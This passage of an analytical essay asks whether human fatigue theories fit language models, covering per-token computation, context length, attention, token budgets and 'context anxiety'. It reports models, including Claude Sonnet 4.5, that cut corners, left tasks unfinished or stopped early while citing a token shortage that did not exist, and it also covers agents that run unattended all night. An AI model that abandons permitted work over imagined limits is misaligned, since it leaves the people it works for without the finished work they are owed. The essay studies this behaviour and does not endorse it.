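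The students worked for 86% of the time and switched to their phones about six times each. Low pay raised the odds of a switch to 1.21 times their average level, and high pay lowered them to 0.83 times that level. Airplane mode did not help predict switching. In an unplanned analysis, each unread notification multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.43, and one that had arrived in the previous 20 seconds or so multiplied them by 3.29.

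A notification, like the telephone call about the match, suddenly makes an alternative more valuable. But its noise can also pull someone's attention from a tax return, whatever the message is worth. Because the experiment didn't compare welcome notifications with worthless ones, the result fits distraction as well as it fits the opportunity-cost account. The experiment also didn't measure whether the students felt more tired when the phone buzzed.

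Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, looked at choices, accuracy and feelings together. Participants made 60 choices between pairs of three tasks: adding 1 to each of four digits shown in turn, adding 3 to each, or doing nothing for ten seconds. Forty-nine people took part at home, and 51 did so in a bare laboratory room without their phones.

People chose to add 3 more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1, so they were not simply avoiding effort. The odds of choosing the harder task were about two and a half times as high in the laboratory, where people who chose to do nothing had no other diversions, as at home. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, and an experimenter's presence may have encouraged the laboratory group. People were equally accurate whatever the alternative was.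 Embrey and colleagues regard this as evidence against Kurzban's account, which predicts that a better alternative should draw effort away from the task. They consider the effect on choices unremarkable, since any theory would predict that people's choices depend on the alternatives.

The ratings of demand fit the opportunity-cost account less well than the accuracy scores do. At home, people found the sums equally demanding whichever alternative they had. In the laboratory, people rated both kinds of addition as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing. But their choices show that they found doing nothing the less attractive alternative, so they were giving up less by adding, and on this account the sums should have felt easier. Perhaps people rated the sums as more demanding because they were comparing them with an empty screen.

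In *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs* (2022), Dora and others measured fatigue itself in four preregistered experiments with 430 people. Participants repeatedly reported how tired they were and chose between a paid task and unpaid leisure. In all four experiments, they chose leisure more often as they became more tired. Two experiments varied how attractive the leisure was, and another varied the value of the paid task. None of these changes detectably affected how tired people became or what they chose.

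The researchers then looked at how much each participant said they valued the leisure activity. In all four experiments, those who valued it more became more tired while working and less tired during leisure. The researchers call this "cautious support" for the opportunity-cost account. Bijleveld's *Choices between labor and leisure in lab and life* summarises what appear to be the same experiments more favourably, reporting the correlation but not the failed manipulations.

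The correlation is weak evidence, because exhausting work could itself make someone look forward to her phone. The failed manipulations are not decisive either, because they did not change people's choices and so may hardly have changed how much people wanted the leisure. A fair test needs an alternative attractive enough to make some people stop working, and fatigue ratings from those who carry on. If those who carry on felt no more tired than before, fatigue could not simply be a signal of what they were missing.

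In the handgrip study by Müller and colleagues, the size of the reward had no detectable effect on ratings of tiredness, but the work was physical, and the researchers varied the reward rather than the alternative. Otto and colleagues write in their review that opportunity costs explain reported fatigue "in part", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### After a simulated working day

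Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel tested the account by changing how tired people were. On two days, sixteen students did the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back in a scanner in the morning and again in the afternoon. They spent the four hours in between learning take-off procedures in a helicopter simulator on one day, and doing undemanding activities of their choice on the other. Reported fatigue rose from 6.3 to 9.5 over the simulator day and fell slightly over the free day.

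The students rated every version of the memory task as more effortful after the simulator than after the free day, with the largest increase for the 1-back. The harder versions still felt harder than the 1-back, but by a smaller margin. The students made no more errors after the simulator.

This pattern does not fit an account based on daydreaming. In the earlier example, with daydreaming worth 6 points a minute, a person gave up 2.4 points a minute more during the 3-back than during the 2-back. That gap should grow to 4 if a long day raises the value of daydreaming to 10, and stay the same if the value stays at 6, but it should not shrink in either case.

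The researchers think that tired people find monotony harder to bear, so they have to push themselves through the 1-back, while the 3-back is challenging enough to hold their attention. A defender of the opportunity-cost account could agree and say that the easy task had lost more of its value than the hard one. That would make the account fit the result, but only by adding an assumption, because the account does not explain why a day in a simulator should make an easy memory task duller.

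The finding is no easier to explain with Müller and colleagues' version of the combined account. In their equation, fatigue multiplies the amount by which effort lowers a task's value, so the hardest task should have worsened the most. With 16 participants and no pay for performance, the study can't overturn either theory, but it suggests that a good theory of fatigue must explain why tired people find easy work so hard.

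## Whether a language model has a resource that effort could drain

No one has measured the resource that depletion theorists believe people draw on, so the case for it rests on how people behave. Whoever runs a language model, however, can read every number in the network at every step. If work drains something in the network, they should be able to find it.

A resource of the kind the theory describes would have to meet five conditions. It must have a level that can rise and fall. Exertion must lower that level, so a supply that drains at the same rate during work and rest doesn't qualify. Different tasks must draw on the same supply, as Mark's argument and his revision supposedly do. Rest must restore it, and later performance must depend on how much is left.

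### What each token costs

The natural measure of exertion in a language model is computation. The network contains a fixed set of numbers, its weights or parameters, which it acquired in training. In one forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a total, which makes about two operations per weight. The network also compares the newest token with the earlier ones in its context, a step called attention, and this takes more work the more tokens there are. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, give the cost of processing one token as roughly

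operations = 2N + 4 × T × L × h × d

N is the number of weights, T the number of tokens in the context, and L the number of layers. Each layer has h attention heads, which make their comparisons separately, and each head represents a token with d numbers.

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and an h × d of 16,384. Processing each token therefore takes 810 billion operations for the weights, plus about 8.3 million for attention to each token in the context.

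| Tokens in context | Operations for the weights (billions) | Operations for attention (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 810 | 8 | 818 |
| 100,000 | 810 | 826 | 1,636 |
| 1,000,000 | 810 | 8,258 | 9,068 |

*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) applies the same arithmetic to a whole text. Reading a million tokens takes this model about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than four-fifths of them for attention. This took 128 processors 77 seconds.

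The common claim that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token is therefore a good approximation only for short contexts. But the amount varies with a token's position in the text, not its difficulty. If a resource were being depleted, less computation would be available for each new token, whereas this model does about 11 times as much for the millionth token as for the thousandth.

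Hard problems take more computation in total, because models that reason before answering write more tokens about them. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) report that the model Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 tokens of reasoning for olympiad mathematics problems and 8,003 for an easier set. In this sense, a model can exert itself more or less, but to show depletion we would still have to find a resource that is lower afterwards.

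### What a finished task leaves behind

As the network processes a token, each layer produces intermediate results that later tokens will need for attention, and the computer stores them to avoid recomputing them. When the network has finished a problem, the text and these stored results remain, and the weights are unchanged. Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the stored results, so they add no information to the text.

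Researchers have built exceptions. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) describes a method that adjusts part of the network while it works on a long text. But this is a kind of training meant to improve the network at the task, and models in ordinary use generally aren't adjusted this way.

The same context therefore gives the same probabilities for the next token, however long the server has been running, with a small qualification. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, although the model was set to always pick the likeliest token, which should have made the answers identical.

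The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and the texts diverge from there. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that answers vary mainly because server load varies.

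This variation depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment, not on how many it has already handled, and there is no reason to expect a busy server's answers to be worse on average. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that doing the same matrix multiplication twice gives results that match to the last digit.

Earlier work can therefore affect later work only through the text still in the context, which often includes little of that work. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?*, studied two Qwen models whose conversations keep the answers but drop the reasoning. A problem that took 30,000 tokens of reasoning may leave only a few lines in the context.

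### The context window as a stock

The best candidate for a resource that effort could drain is the free space in the context window. Every task uses some of it, and it can run out. A window of 128,000 tokens has room for about four average olympiad problems at the rate Qwen uses tokens, if the reasoning stays in the window.

A trivial token takes up as much space in a model's context window as the one that completes a proof, regardless of the effort behind either. A user who pastes in a long novel can fill the window before the model has solved anything.

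Rest doesn't restore space in the context window either. A conversation left overnight has exactly as much room in the morning, but deleting the text frees all the space at once. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, recommends a milder form of deletion called *compaction*, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the window, then continues in a new window that starts with the summary. Compaction frees space by discarding most of the earlier conversation, whereas a person can recover from a morning's work without forgetting most of it.

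The amount of free space in a language model's context window doesn't affect the model's forward passes until there is no room for another token. However, the model may behave differently if its context includes a statement that few tokens remain.

Performance can still fall long before the context window is full. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave models the values of 50 variables, followed by unrelated essays, and then asked for the sum of three of the variables. Llama-3.1-8B was right 96% of the time without the essays. With about 7,000 tokens of input, its accuracy fell by more than half, but about 95% of its window was still empty, so a shortage of space did not cause the drop.

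### Attention is shared out, not used up

Anthropic has a different resource in mind when it writes of an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. In each attention head, the tokens in the context receive shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence the model needs as

share = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + the sum of the same quantity for all other tokens)

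where s is a score for how well the evidence matches what the network is looking for.

Suppose eˢ is 1,000 for the evidence and 0.1 for each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens. The evidence gets 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91% of the attention. Adding one token with an eˢ of 900 lowers that share to 50%, a larger drop than all 1,000 irrelevant tokens caused together.

A language model divides its attention among the tokens in a text, and the shares add up to 1 whether it is processing the first token or the millionth. This limits how much it can attend to at once, but the capacity does not shrink with use. A long text spreads attention more thinly, and removing the text reverses this immediately.

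Liu tested the idea by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asking for the code. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time when the sentence was surrounded by up to about 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when similar statements about secret codes filled the same space, mostly because of statements that gave the river a different code.

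Du and colleagues concluded that length by itself is harmful, because accuracy fell even when the padding was blank space or was hidden from attention altogether. Liu objects that hiding the padding leaves a kind of gap that never occurs in training. In Liu's task, hidden padding lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same padding did no harm when left visible. But in one of Liu's own tests, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut accuracy on exam questions from 59% to 36%. Liu's models were also small, and finding a code is much easier than solving a problem, so length may still matter for reasoning.

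It hardly matters for the resource account who is right, because in both sets of experiments the model had processed only padding, and had not worked on any earlier problems, when its performance fell.

### Shorter reasoning after Shakespeare

The results most like human fatigue come from Rodionov and colleagues, who gave models the same problem alone and after an unrelated one. When olympiad problems came second rather than alone, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from 28,771 tokens to 17,404 and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less on a set of science questions, but its accuracy barely changed. In a closer analysis of other Qwen reasoning, most of what the model cut was the checking it would otherwise have done after reaching a possible answer, which a tired person might well skip too.

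However, the researchers also put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before the problem. Qwen then wrote 16,415 tokens and got 67.8% right, so the extract had about the same effect as solving another problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the extract and the earlier problem differed in length. On the science questions, four of the five models shortened their reasoning more after a problem than after Shakespeare. Solving a problem may therefore add to the effect, but a model can shorten its reasoning without having solved one first.

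The shorter reasoning seems to be partly learned in training. Rodionov and colleagues further trained a smaller model on examples preceded by irrelevant text. Afterwards it wrote 2,806 tokens per problem with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text and 2,869 without. Its accuracy was still slightly lower with the irrelevant text, 93.8% against 96.1%, so longer reasoning did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy.

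Earlier problems can also improve performance. He and colleagues had models solve four unrelated problems in one conversation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B got 61% right when a problem came first and 41% when it came later. On science questions, its score rose from 64% to 75%. A drained resource could explain the drop in mathematics but not the gain in science.

### An index of "cognitive fatigue"

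Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, apply the word to language models directly. They define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes a long text, and they measure it on a scale from 0 to 1:

fatigue index = 0.40 × attention loss + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift

The attention loss is the share of attention that does not go to the opening of the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, and the penalty applies when the spread is much too narrow or much too wide. Drift is how far the network's internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt, as a fraction of a fixed maximum.

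Suppose the prompt gets 0.2 of the attention, entropy is half the lowest value the researchers consider healthy, and drift is half its maximum. The index is then 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is above the 0.50 threshold at which the researchers' monitoring system raises an alert.

In 27,405 texts by the small model OPT-2.7B, the index correlated with repetition at 0.82 to 0.86. It also identified the most repetitive texts better than any of its three parts alone. Marwah and colleagues then compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion weights. Among the smallest, models trained to follow instructions gave their next token too high a probability sooner than models without this training, but at around 7 billion weights the pattern reversed. Drift grew at a similar rate in most of the models, whatever their size.

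None of the three signals measures a resource being used up or a waste product building up. The attention loss reflects how the network divides its attention, entropy describes its current predictions, and drift is a distance from a starting point. Drift comes closest to a waste product because it tends to grow as the text gets longer, but the network computes its state from the text and the weights, so clearing the text also removes the drift.

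Marwah and colleagues base the index on five axioms, one of which is that less attention to the prompt must never lower the index. They write that these axioms do not "constitute a mechanistic theory of why degradation occurs", and they call the term cognitive fatigue an "intentional analogy".

The timing does not suggest exhaustion either. The index rose most sharply in the first five tokens, or the first few words. It was also about as high for trivia questions (0.83 on average) as for questions that require several steps of reasoning (0.82), though a model this small may not have done much reasoning on either. No text was longer than 120 tokens, so the study cannot show what happens over hours of work. The index also includes entropy, which tends to be low in repetitive text, so it was always likely to track repetition.

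In an earlier demonstration, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *Chatsparent*, lowered a version of the index without giving the model any rest. Repeating the prompt partway through the text reduced the average from 0.36 to 0.32, and adjusting the randomness of token selection reduced it to 0.31. They report only one example, but there is other evidence that repeating the prompt helps. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports that repeating the instructions just before a question recovered much of the accuracy that models had lost after a long conversation. The models had often lost accuracy only because they had stopped giving answers in the required format.

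### Mistakes the model never made

The N-back task from psychology can produce something that looks like fatigue in a language model. Hu and Lewis (2024) gave several models sequences of 24 letters in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*. Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back correctly, but from about halfway through it more often did the 1-back. Llama 3.1 70B, a stronger model, stayed on the 2-back throughout.

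Hu and Lewis suspected that Gemma was following its own earlier mistakes. They wrote 1-back answers into the record as if the model had given them, and the more they added, the more 1-back answers it gave afterwards. Correct answers had much less influence. Gemma's performance therefore got worse because of mistakes it had never made, so exertion cannot explain the decline.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the researchers repeated it to match the length of each original reply, so the harm came from the content of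 the old replies rather than their length.

### Hard and easy histories of equal length

None of these experiments compares hard with easy work while keeping everything else the same. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest. When a model got the first mathematics problem in a conversation wrong, its accuracy on the later ones was 60%, compared with 80% when it was given the same problems alone. After a correct first answer, the difference was about half a percentage point. The larger drop might be an effect of exertion, since wrong answers tend to come from hard problems, but a wrong answer also leaves a mistake in the context, and the later problems in those conversations were harder too.

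A better test would give a model one of two histories, each 20,000 tokens long, followed by the same new problem. One history would contain ten hard problems with the model's solutions, and the other ten easy problems that it had solved at greater length. The reasoning would have to stay in the context, or the hard history would shrink to ten short answers. Every answer in both histories should be correct, and both sets of problems should be equally unlike the new one, so that they compete with it equally for attention. If the model normally gets 80% right, about 6,300 answers after each history would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of two percentage points.

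If the model did worse after the hard history, the result would resemble ego depletion. Researchers could then separate the work from the record of it, which is impossible with people, by giving the hard history to a fresh copy of the model that had solved nothing. The same context gives the same probabilities, so the fresh copy would do just as badly, apart from rounding differences. The copy that had solved the hard problems would do as well as ever if it were given the easy history instead.

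The harm would then have to come from something in the text, perhaps the abandoned attempts that hard solutions tend to contain. Researchers could test this by deleting those attempts, padding the history back to 20,000 tokens with neutral text, and seeing whether accuracy recovered.

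## Whether a language model can face an opportunity cost

The opportunity-cost account does not require a resource to be depleted, so it could apply to a language model even if work drains nothing in the network. An opportunity cost can exist without competing goals, which weakens the usual objection that a model has none and therefore gives up nothing by continuing. For example, a field planted with wheat cannot also grow barley, so planting wheat has an opportunity cost, which the farmer bears rather than the field. Applying the account to a language model likewise requires asking whether the model or someone else bears the opportunity cost.

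A system must meet four conditions to become fatigued in the way Kurzban and colleagues describe. First, it must have some process that cannot serve two uses at once. Second, it must have alternatives whose value can affect what it does. Third, it must compare their value with that of the present task. Fourth, the result must act as a signal that changes how much the system engages with the task as the work goes on.

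The field meets only the exclusive-use condition. The changing signal distinguishes fatigue from ordinary planning. Someone who decides at breakfast to do an hour of arithmetic and then call her sister has weighed an opportunity cost, but the decision has not made her tired.

### A single forward pass

The woman cannot multiply and plan a birthday party at the same time, but a server that processes requests in a batch uses the same network weights for many conversations at once.

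Within a conversation, tokens compete for shares of attention, which is a little like the human bottleneck. But during a forward pass the network has no alternative task, and it cannot stop halfway to switch to a better one. The processor could have been handling another customer's request, but that opportunity cost falls on whoever runs the machine.

### Choosing how long to reason

A real conflict arises once the model is writing text, because its next token can either continue the reasoning or begin the answer. But it is hard to say what the model loses by reasoning for longer. A person who finishes early can go to the beach, while the model computes nothing more in that conversation until the next message arrives. With frozen weights, it also has no equivalent of the offline processing that Agrawal and colleagues think tired people need. The user, however, waits longer and pays more when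 the model keeps reasoning.

A language model can face an opportunity cost when two problems share a limited number of tokens. Suppose a model has 2,000 tokens left. Using them on problem A would raise its chance of solving A from 0.6 to 0.7, and using them on problem B would raise its chance of solving B from 0.2 to 0.5. With each solution worth one point, the expected score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 if the model works on A and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if it works on B. Working on A gains 0.1 and has an opportunity cost of 0.3. The model should choose A only if a solution to A is worth more than three times as much as a solution to B.

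The model should sometimes switch partway. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens spent on B would gain 0.25 and the next 1,000 only 0.05, while the first 1,000 spent on A would gain 0.07 and the next 1,000 only 0.03. After 1,000 tokens on B, spending another 1,000 there would gain 0.05 but give up the 0.07 available from A. The model should therefore switch to A, for a total gain of 0.32.

A shared budget creates an opportunity cost without fatigue, though from outside the model's behavior could look like someone tiring of a problem. The model is as good at B as it was when it started, and the numbers would be the same whether it had just written 100,000 tokens or none. If it had 4,000 tokens left, it could finish both problems, and neither would have an opportunity cost unless there were a third.

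The opportunity cost is the model's own only if its training or instructions make the score affect what it does. Otherwise, the loss falls on whoever wanted both problems solved.

### Agents and the people who pay for them

A model comes closer to having alternatives of its own when it works as an agent, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor to work through long tasks. An agent fixing the first of ten bugs could be working on any of the other nine instead.

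Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets developers give such an agent an advisory number of tokens for the whole job. The model receives a countdown of the tokens left and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. In the guide's example, an agent checking software for security problems starts with 100,000 tokens and has 95,000 left after its first step. In its second step it reads 2,800 tokens of a tool's output and writes 4,000, which leaves 88,200. A token of tool output reduces the budget as much as a token of reasoning, so the countdown does not measure exertion. It still changes behaviour during the job, because the model also reasons less as the budget shrinks.

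An agent with a countdown therefore meets the condition about exclusive use, and arguably the one about a changing signal. It is less clear whether the agent compares the values of its tasks, because it could slow down as the countdown falls without judging which of the remaining bugs matters most.

Agents can also avoid the conflict in a way people cannot. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends letting the model hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other copies of a model, and keep working while they run. With enough copies, the agent can fix all ten bugs at once, and it is then limited by someone else's money rather than by its own attention.

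That person may need protection from an agent that never tires. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, warns that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost" and may retry an unreliable test until morning. Avilla describes a remedy, a spending cap that pauses the session. A human programmer would have become bored or tired long before then, and on the opportunity-cost account those feelings serve as a signal to stop. An agent that carries on all night seems to lack this signal, even though its work has a large opportunity cost for the operator, who could have used the processors or the money for something else.

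### Putting a price on tokens

Developers can pass that cost on to the model. The simplest way is a length penalty in training, which rewards right answers and charges for tokens:

reward = value of a right answer − price × tokens used

If a right answer is worth 1 point and every 1,000 tokens used subtract 0.1, using 2,000 more tokens subtracts 0.2. The extra tokens are worth using on problem B, where they add 0.3, but not on problem A, where they add 0.1. If every 1,000 tokens subtracted 0.04, they would be worth using on both problems, and at 0.2, on neither.

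*Rational metareasoning*, which means reasoning about how much to reason, applies the same comparison to each further step of reasoning. A system should continue only while the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the computation required. Developers can train a model to do this by rewarding its reasoning for how much it raises the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for length. Unlike a plain length penalty, which leaves full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning didn't help, this reward discourages long deliberation about questions the model could have answered straight away.

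Effort settings let users adjust the trade-off after training. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends high effort for most tasks and lower settings for routine work, where the model may otherwise deliberate more than it needs to. Companies also adjust the trade-off themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, which helped with hard problems but used more tokens, and Anthropic spent weeks tuning its coding product for the model before releasing the model.

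A penalty on tokens can reflect an opportunity cost and lead a model to use fewer of them, even if the model doesn't know what the alternatives are. With only this penalty, the model should use as many tokens on problem A when problem B is waiting as when there is nothing else to do. On Kurzban's account, however, engagement should change with the alternatives.

### Whether models find the same problems costly

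Even if a model has learned an opportunity cost for reasoning, users may not be able to change it easily. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave six kinds of reasoning problem to two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort. They compared the length of the models' reasoning with how long people had spent on the same problems.

The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. The correlation across the six kinds of problem was 0.89 at every effort setting, though six points are few for a correlation. Within each kind, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. In arithmetic, 47 of 48 comparisons went the same way as in people, with harder sums (those with more digits or a carry, for example) taking more tokens.

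Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting limits how much a model can write, and that training has already fixed how it divides its reasoning among problems. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the settings barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, so that part of the experiment could hardly have shown that effort changes the pattern. The statistical tests favoured no change but were inconclusive. Other models may respond more, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can work for many minutes on a single hard request at higher settings.

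The similarity to people also doesn't show that either system is comparing the work with something else it could do. Response times and token counts show only how much work a problem takes. A large pile of dishes takes longer than a small one both by hand and in a dishwasher, though only the person might be reluctant to start.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) describes the behaviour most like giving up. The company had moved its programming agent, Devin, to this new Anthropic model, the first it had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates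 were very precise.

Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough to prevent it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition had more success using a version of the model with a million-token window and stopping at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally.

This trick changed only how much room the model appeared to have, not how much it could use. That suggests the shortcuts came from the model's estimate of its room rather than from difficulty processing a long text. However, Cognition published no figures or controlled comparison, and the million-token version might have differed in other ways.

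Anthropic's engineers reported the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction, or summarising the earlier conversation, was not enough to fix it, so they had to clear the context window and give the job to a fresh agent with notes on its progress. Anthropic gave developers a sample prompt and advised them to tell the model that its window would be compacted automatically, so it should not stop early to save tokens.

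### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety more systematically with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same at every size, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 12 disks need 4,095.

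The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and analysed 1,585 answers. Another language model searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. They attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model had made such a statement, and to a lack of ability if it had not.

| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Puzzles solved |
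|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Sonnet 4.5, which caused Cognition so much trouble, is near the bottom, but the two reports concern different mistakes. Cognition's agent underestimated how many tokens it had left, whereas Igbinedion and colleagues looked for models that overestimated how many they needed.

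After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, answers with signs of context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. Correct answers with such signs were 2,323 tokens (54%) longer than correct answers without them. These are correlations, and a model that has started on a clumsy method may both comment on length and get the puzzle wrong. The analysis adjusts for model and puzzle size separately, so it does not fully account for some models starting to fail at smaller sizes than others.

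The researchers favour the explanation that models overestimate the tokens a solution needs. The models' estimates were about 24% too high in answers with context anxiety and about 19% too low in the others. But the researchers collected these estimates only after the model had finished, by showing it its final answer and asking how many tokens that answer contained, leaving out the reasoning. A model that had given up was therefore estimating the length of whatever it had written in place of a solution. Its error may be related to the one that made it give up, but nobody measured how many tokens it had expected a solution to need.

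Sometimes "too long" was correct. By Igbinedion and colleagues' own figures, each move takes the Claude models about 25 tokens to write, so the 12-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens, but those models could write at most 64,000. The paper nevertheless describes every puzzle as well within the models' limits. It also reports 2% accuracy for Sonnet 4.5 at this size, which is hard to explain. Puzzles with 12 disks account for more than a third of each Claude model's failures. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the same answer would take about 53,000 of 60,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning if reasoning counts towards the limit.

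The complaint is more clearly mistaken in a second experiment, where models had to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Even the largest grids needed only about 24 moves, each written on a short line. Answers that mentioned length were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter than correct answers that didn't mention it, so only the finding about accuracy matched the first task.

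Detecting the complaint is also difficult. Six judge models agreed with each other 78% of the time in pairwise comparisons. The combined judges found context anxiety in 21% of the cases without it and missed it in 20% of the cases with it, judged by the consensus of three people on 50 examples. Such errors probably don't explain the large gap between DeepSeek and Gemini, but they may explain the smaller gaps in the table.

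### Training the complaint away

Igbinedion and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that solved the puzzle without any complaint about length. In one version, they trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. The share of answers showing signs of context anxiety fell from 28% to 12% with 5 disks, and from 63% to 34% with 7.

Accuracy improved much less. The trained model solved 25 of 30 puzzles with 5 disks, up from 23, and 2 of 30 with 7 disks, up from 1. It wrote as many as 38,000 tokens before failing, whereas the original had often given up. The original model may therefore have been right that it would fail most of the 7-disk puzzles, though for a different reason than it gave.

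The gain was larger on the small grids, which the training had not included. The trained model solved 9 of 30, up from 1. However, a control model trained on all correct reasoning, including the complaints, solved 7, so most of that gain did not depend on removing the complaints. The control solved only 14 of the 30 5-disk puzzles, fewer than the original model, which is better evidence that the filtering helped. The experiment shows that training can change how readily a model gives up, but it is less convincing evidence that giving up kept the model from succeeding.

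### Whether newer models still do it

Context anxiety seems to have become rare in Anthropic's models, but not to have disappeared. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic's engineers moved their system from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and clearing the context window had become "dead weight". In an earlier account, the company said only that the behaviour had been largely removed.

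It returned in a milder form in Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. The guide to Fable 5 warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens mostly when the software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or reassure the model that plenty of context remains. A sample instruction in Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1, released in September, still includes the sentence "Do not stop because the context or session is long."

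### Saving, switching or misjudging

Context anxiety could be a learned policy of conservation, an opportunity-cost signal, or a mistaken estimate of what is feasible.

A model could easily learn to conserve tokens. If it runs out in training before it has given an answer, it gets no reward, so training should favour models that wrap up in time. Such a model would resemble people as the conservation version of the resource account describes them. This fits Cognition's remedy and the effect of visible countdowns. It also fits a warning in the guide to task budgets that if a developer's software subtracts the same tokens twice, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up early. In each case, the model's behaviour depends on how many tokens it appears to have left. However, the model would be saving space or permission to write, not a capacity that hard work drains.

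There is much less evidence for an opportunity-cost signal. Someone who gives up on a puzzle can do something more enjoyable, but each model in the Hanoi experiment had only one puzzle, so giving up freed no tokens for another task. The models might still have learned in training to weigh an answer's length against its value. That would explain why they refused to write long lists of moves, but not why they would object to 24 short lines. None of these studies varied what else the model could do or what its answer was worth.

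A mistaken estimate better explains the objections to short answers, and Cognition observed one directly. But misjudging the number of tokens doesn't by itself make anyone stop. Someone who leaves a party early because her watch is fast also has a policy of catching the last train. The best explanation for Sonnet 4.5's behavior is probably a sensible policy combined with a wrong estimate. The Hanoi results are more mixed, because some models were right that they could not write out the answer.

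According to the guide to task budgets, Claude may refuse a job, cut it down or stop early when its budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. This looks just like context anxiety, except that Claude is right that it has too few tokens to finish. Observers therefore can't identify context anxiety from this behavior alone, and need to know how many tokens the job would have taken.

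### Models that can leave

A model that can leave a conversation has at least one alternative to continuing it. In 2025, Danielle Ensign and two colleagues let models leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. When the models continued real users' conversations, they left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. The researchers estimated that the rate in actual use would be lower, between 0.06% and 7%. In the same year, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in its chat application.

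A model's decision to leave suggests that some conversations can matter enough to it to affect whether it continues. But unlike a person who walks out of a dull meeting, a model that ends a conversation has nothing else to go on to, so we can learn from its choice how it responds to the present conversation but little about the value of an alternative. The wide range of leaving rates also suggests that the choice depends heavily on how the exit is offered. Leaving would be evidence of fatigue only if it became more likely after longer or harder work, even when the user stayed just as polite.

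### Changing only what else is worth doing

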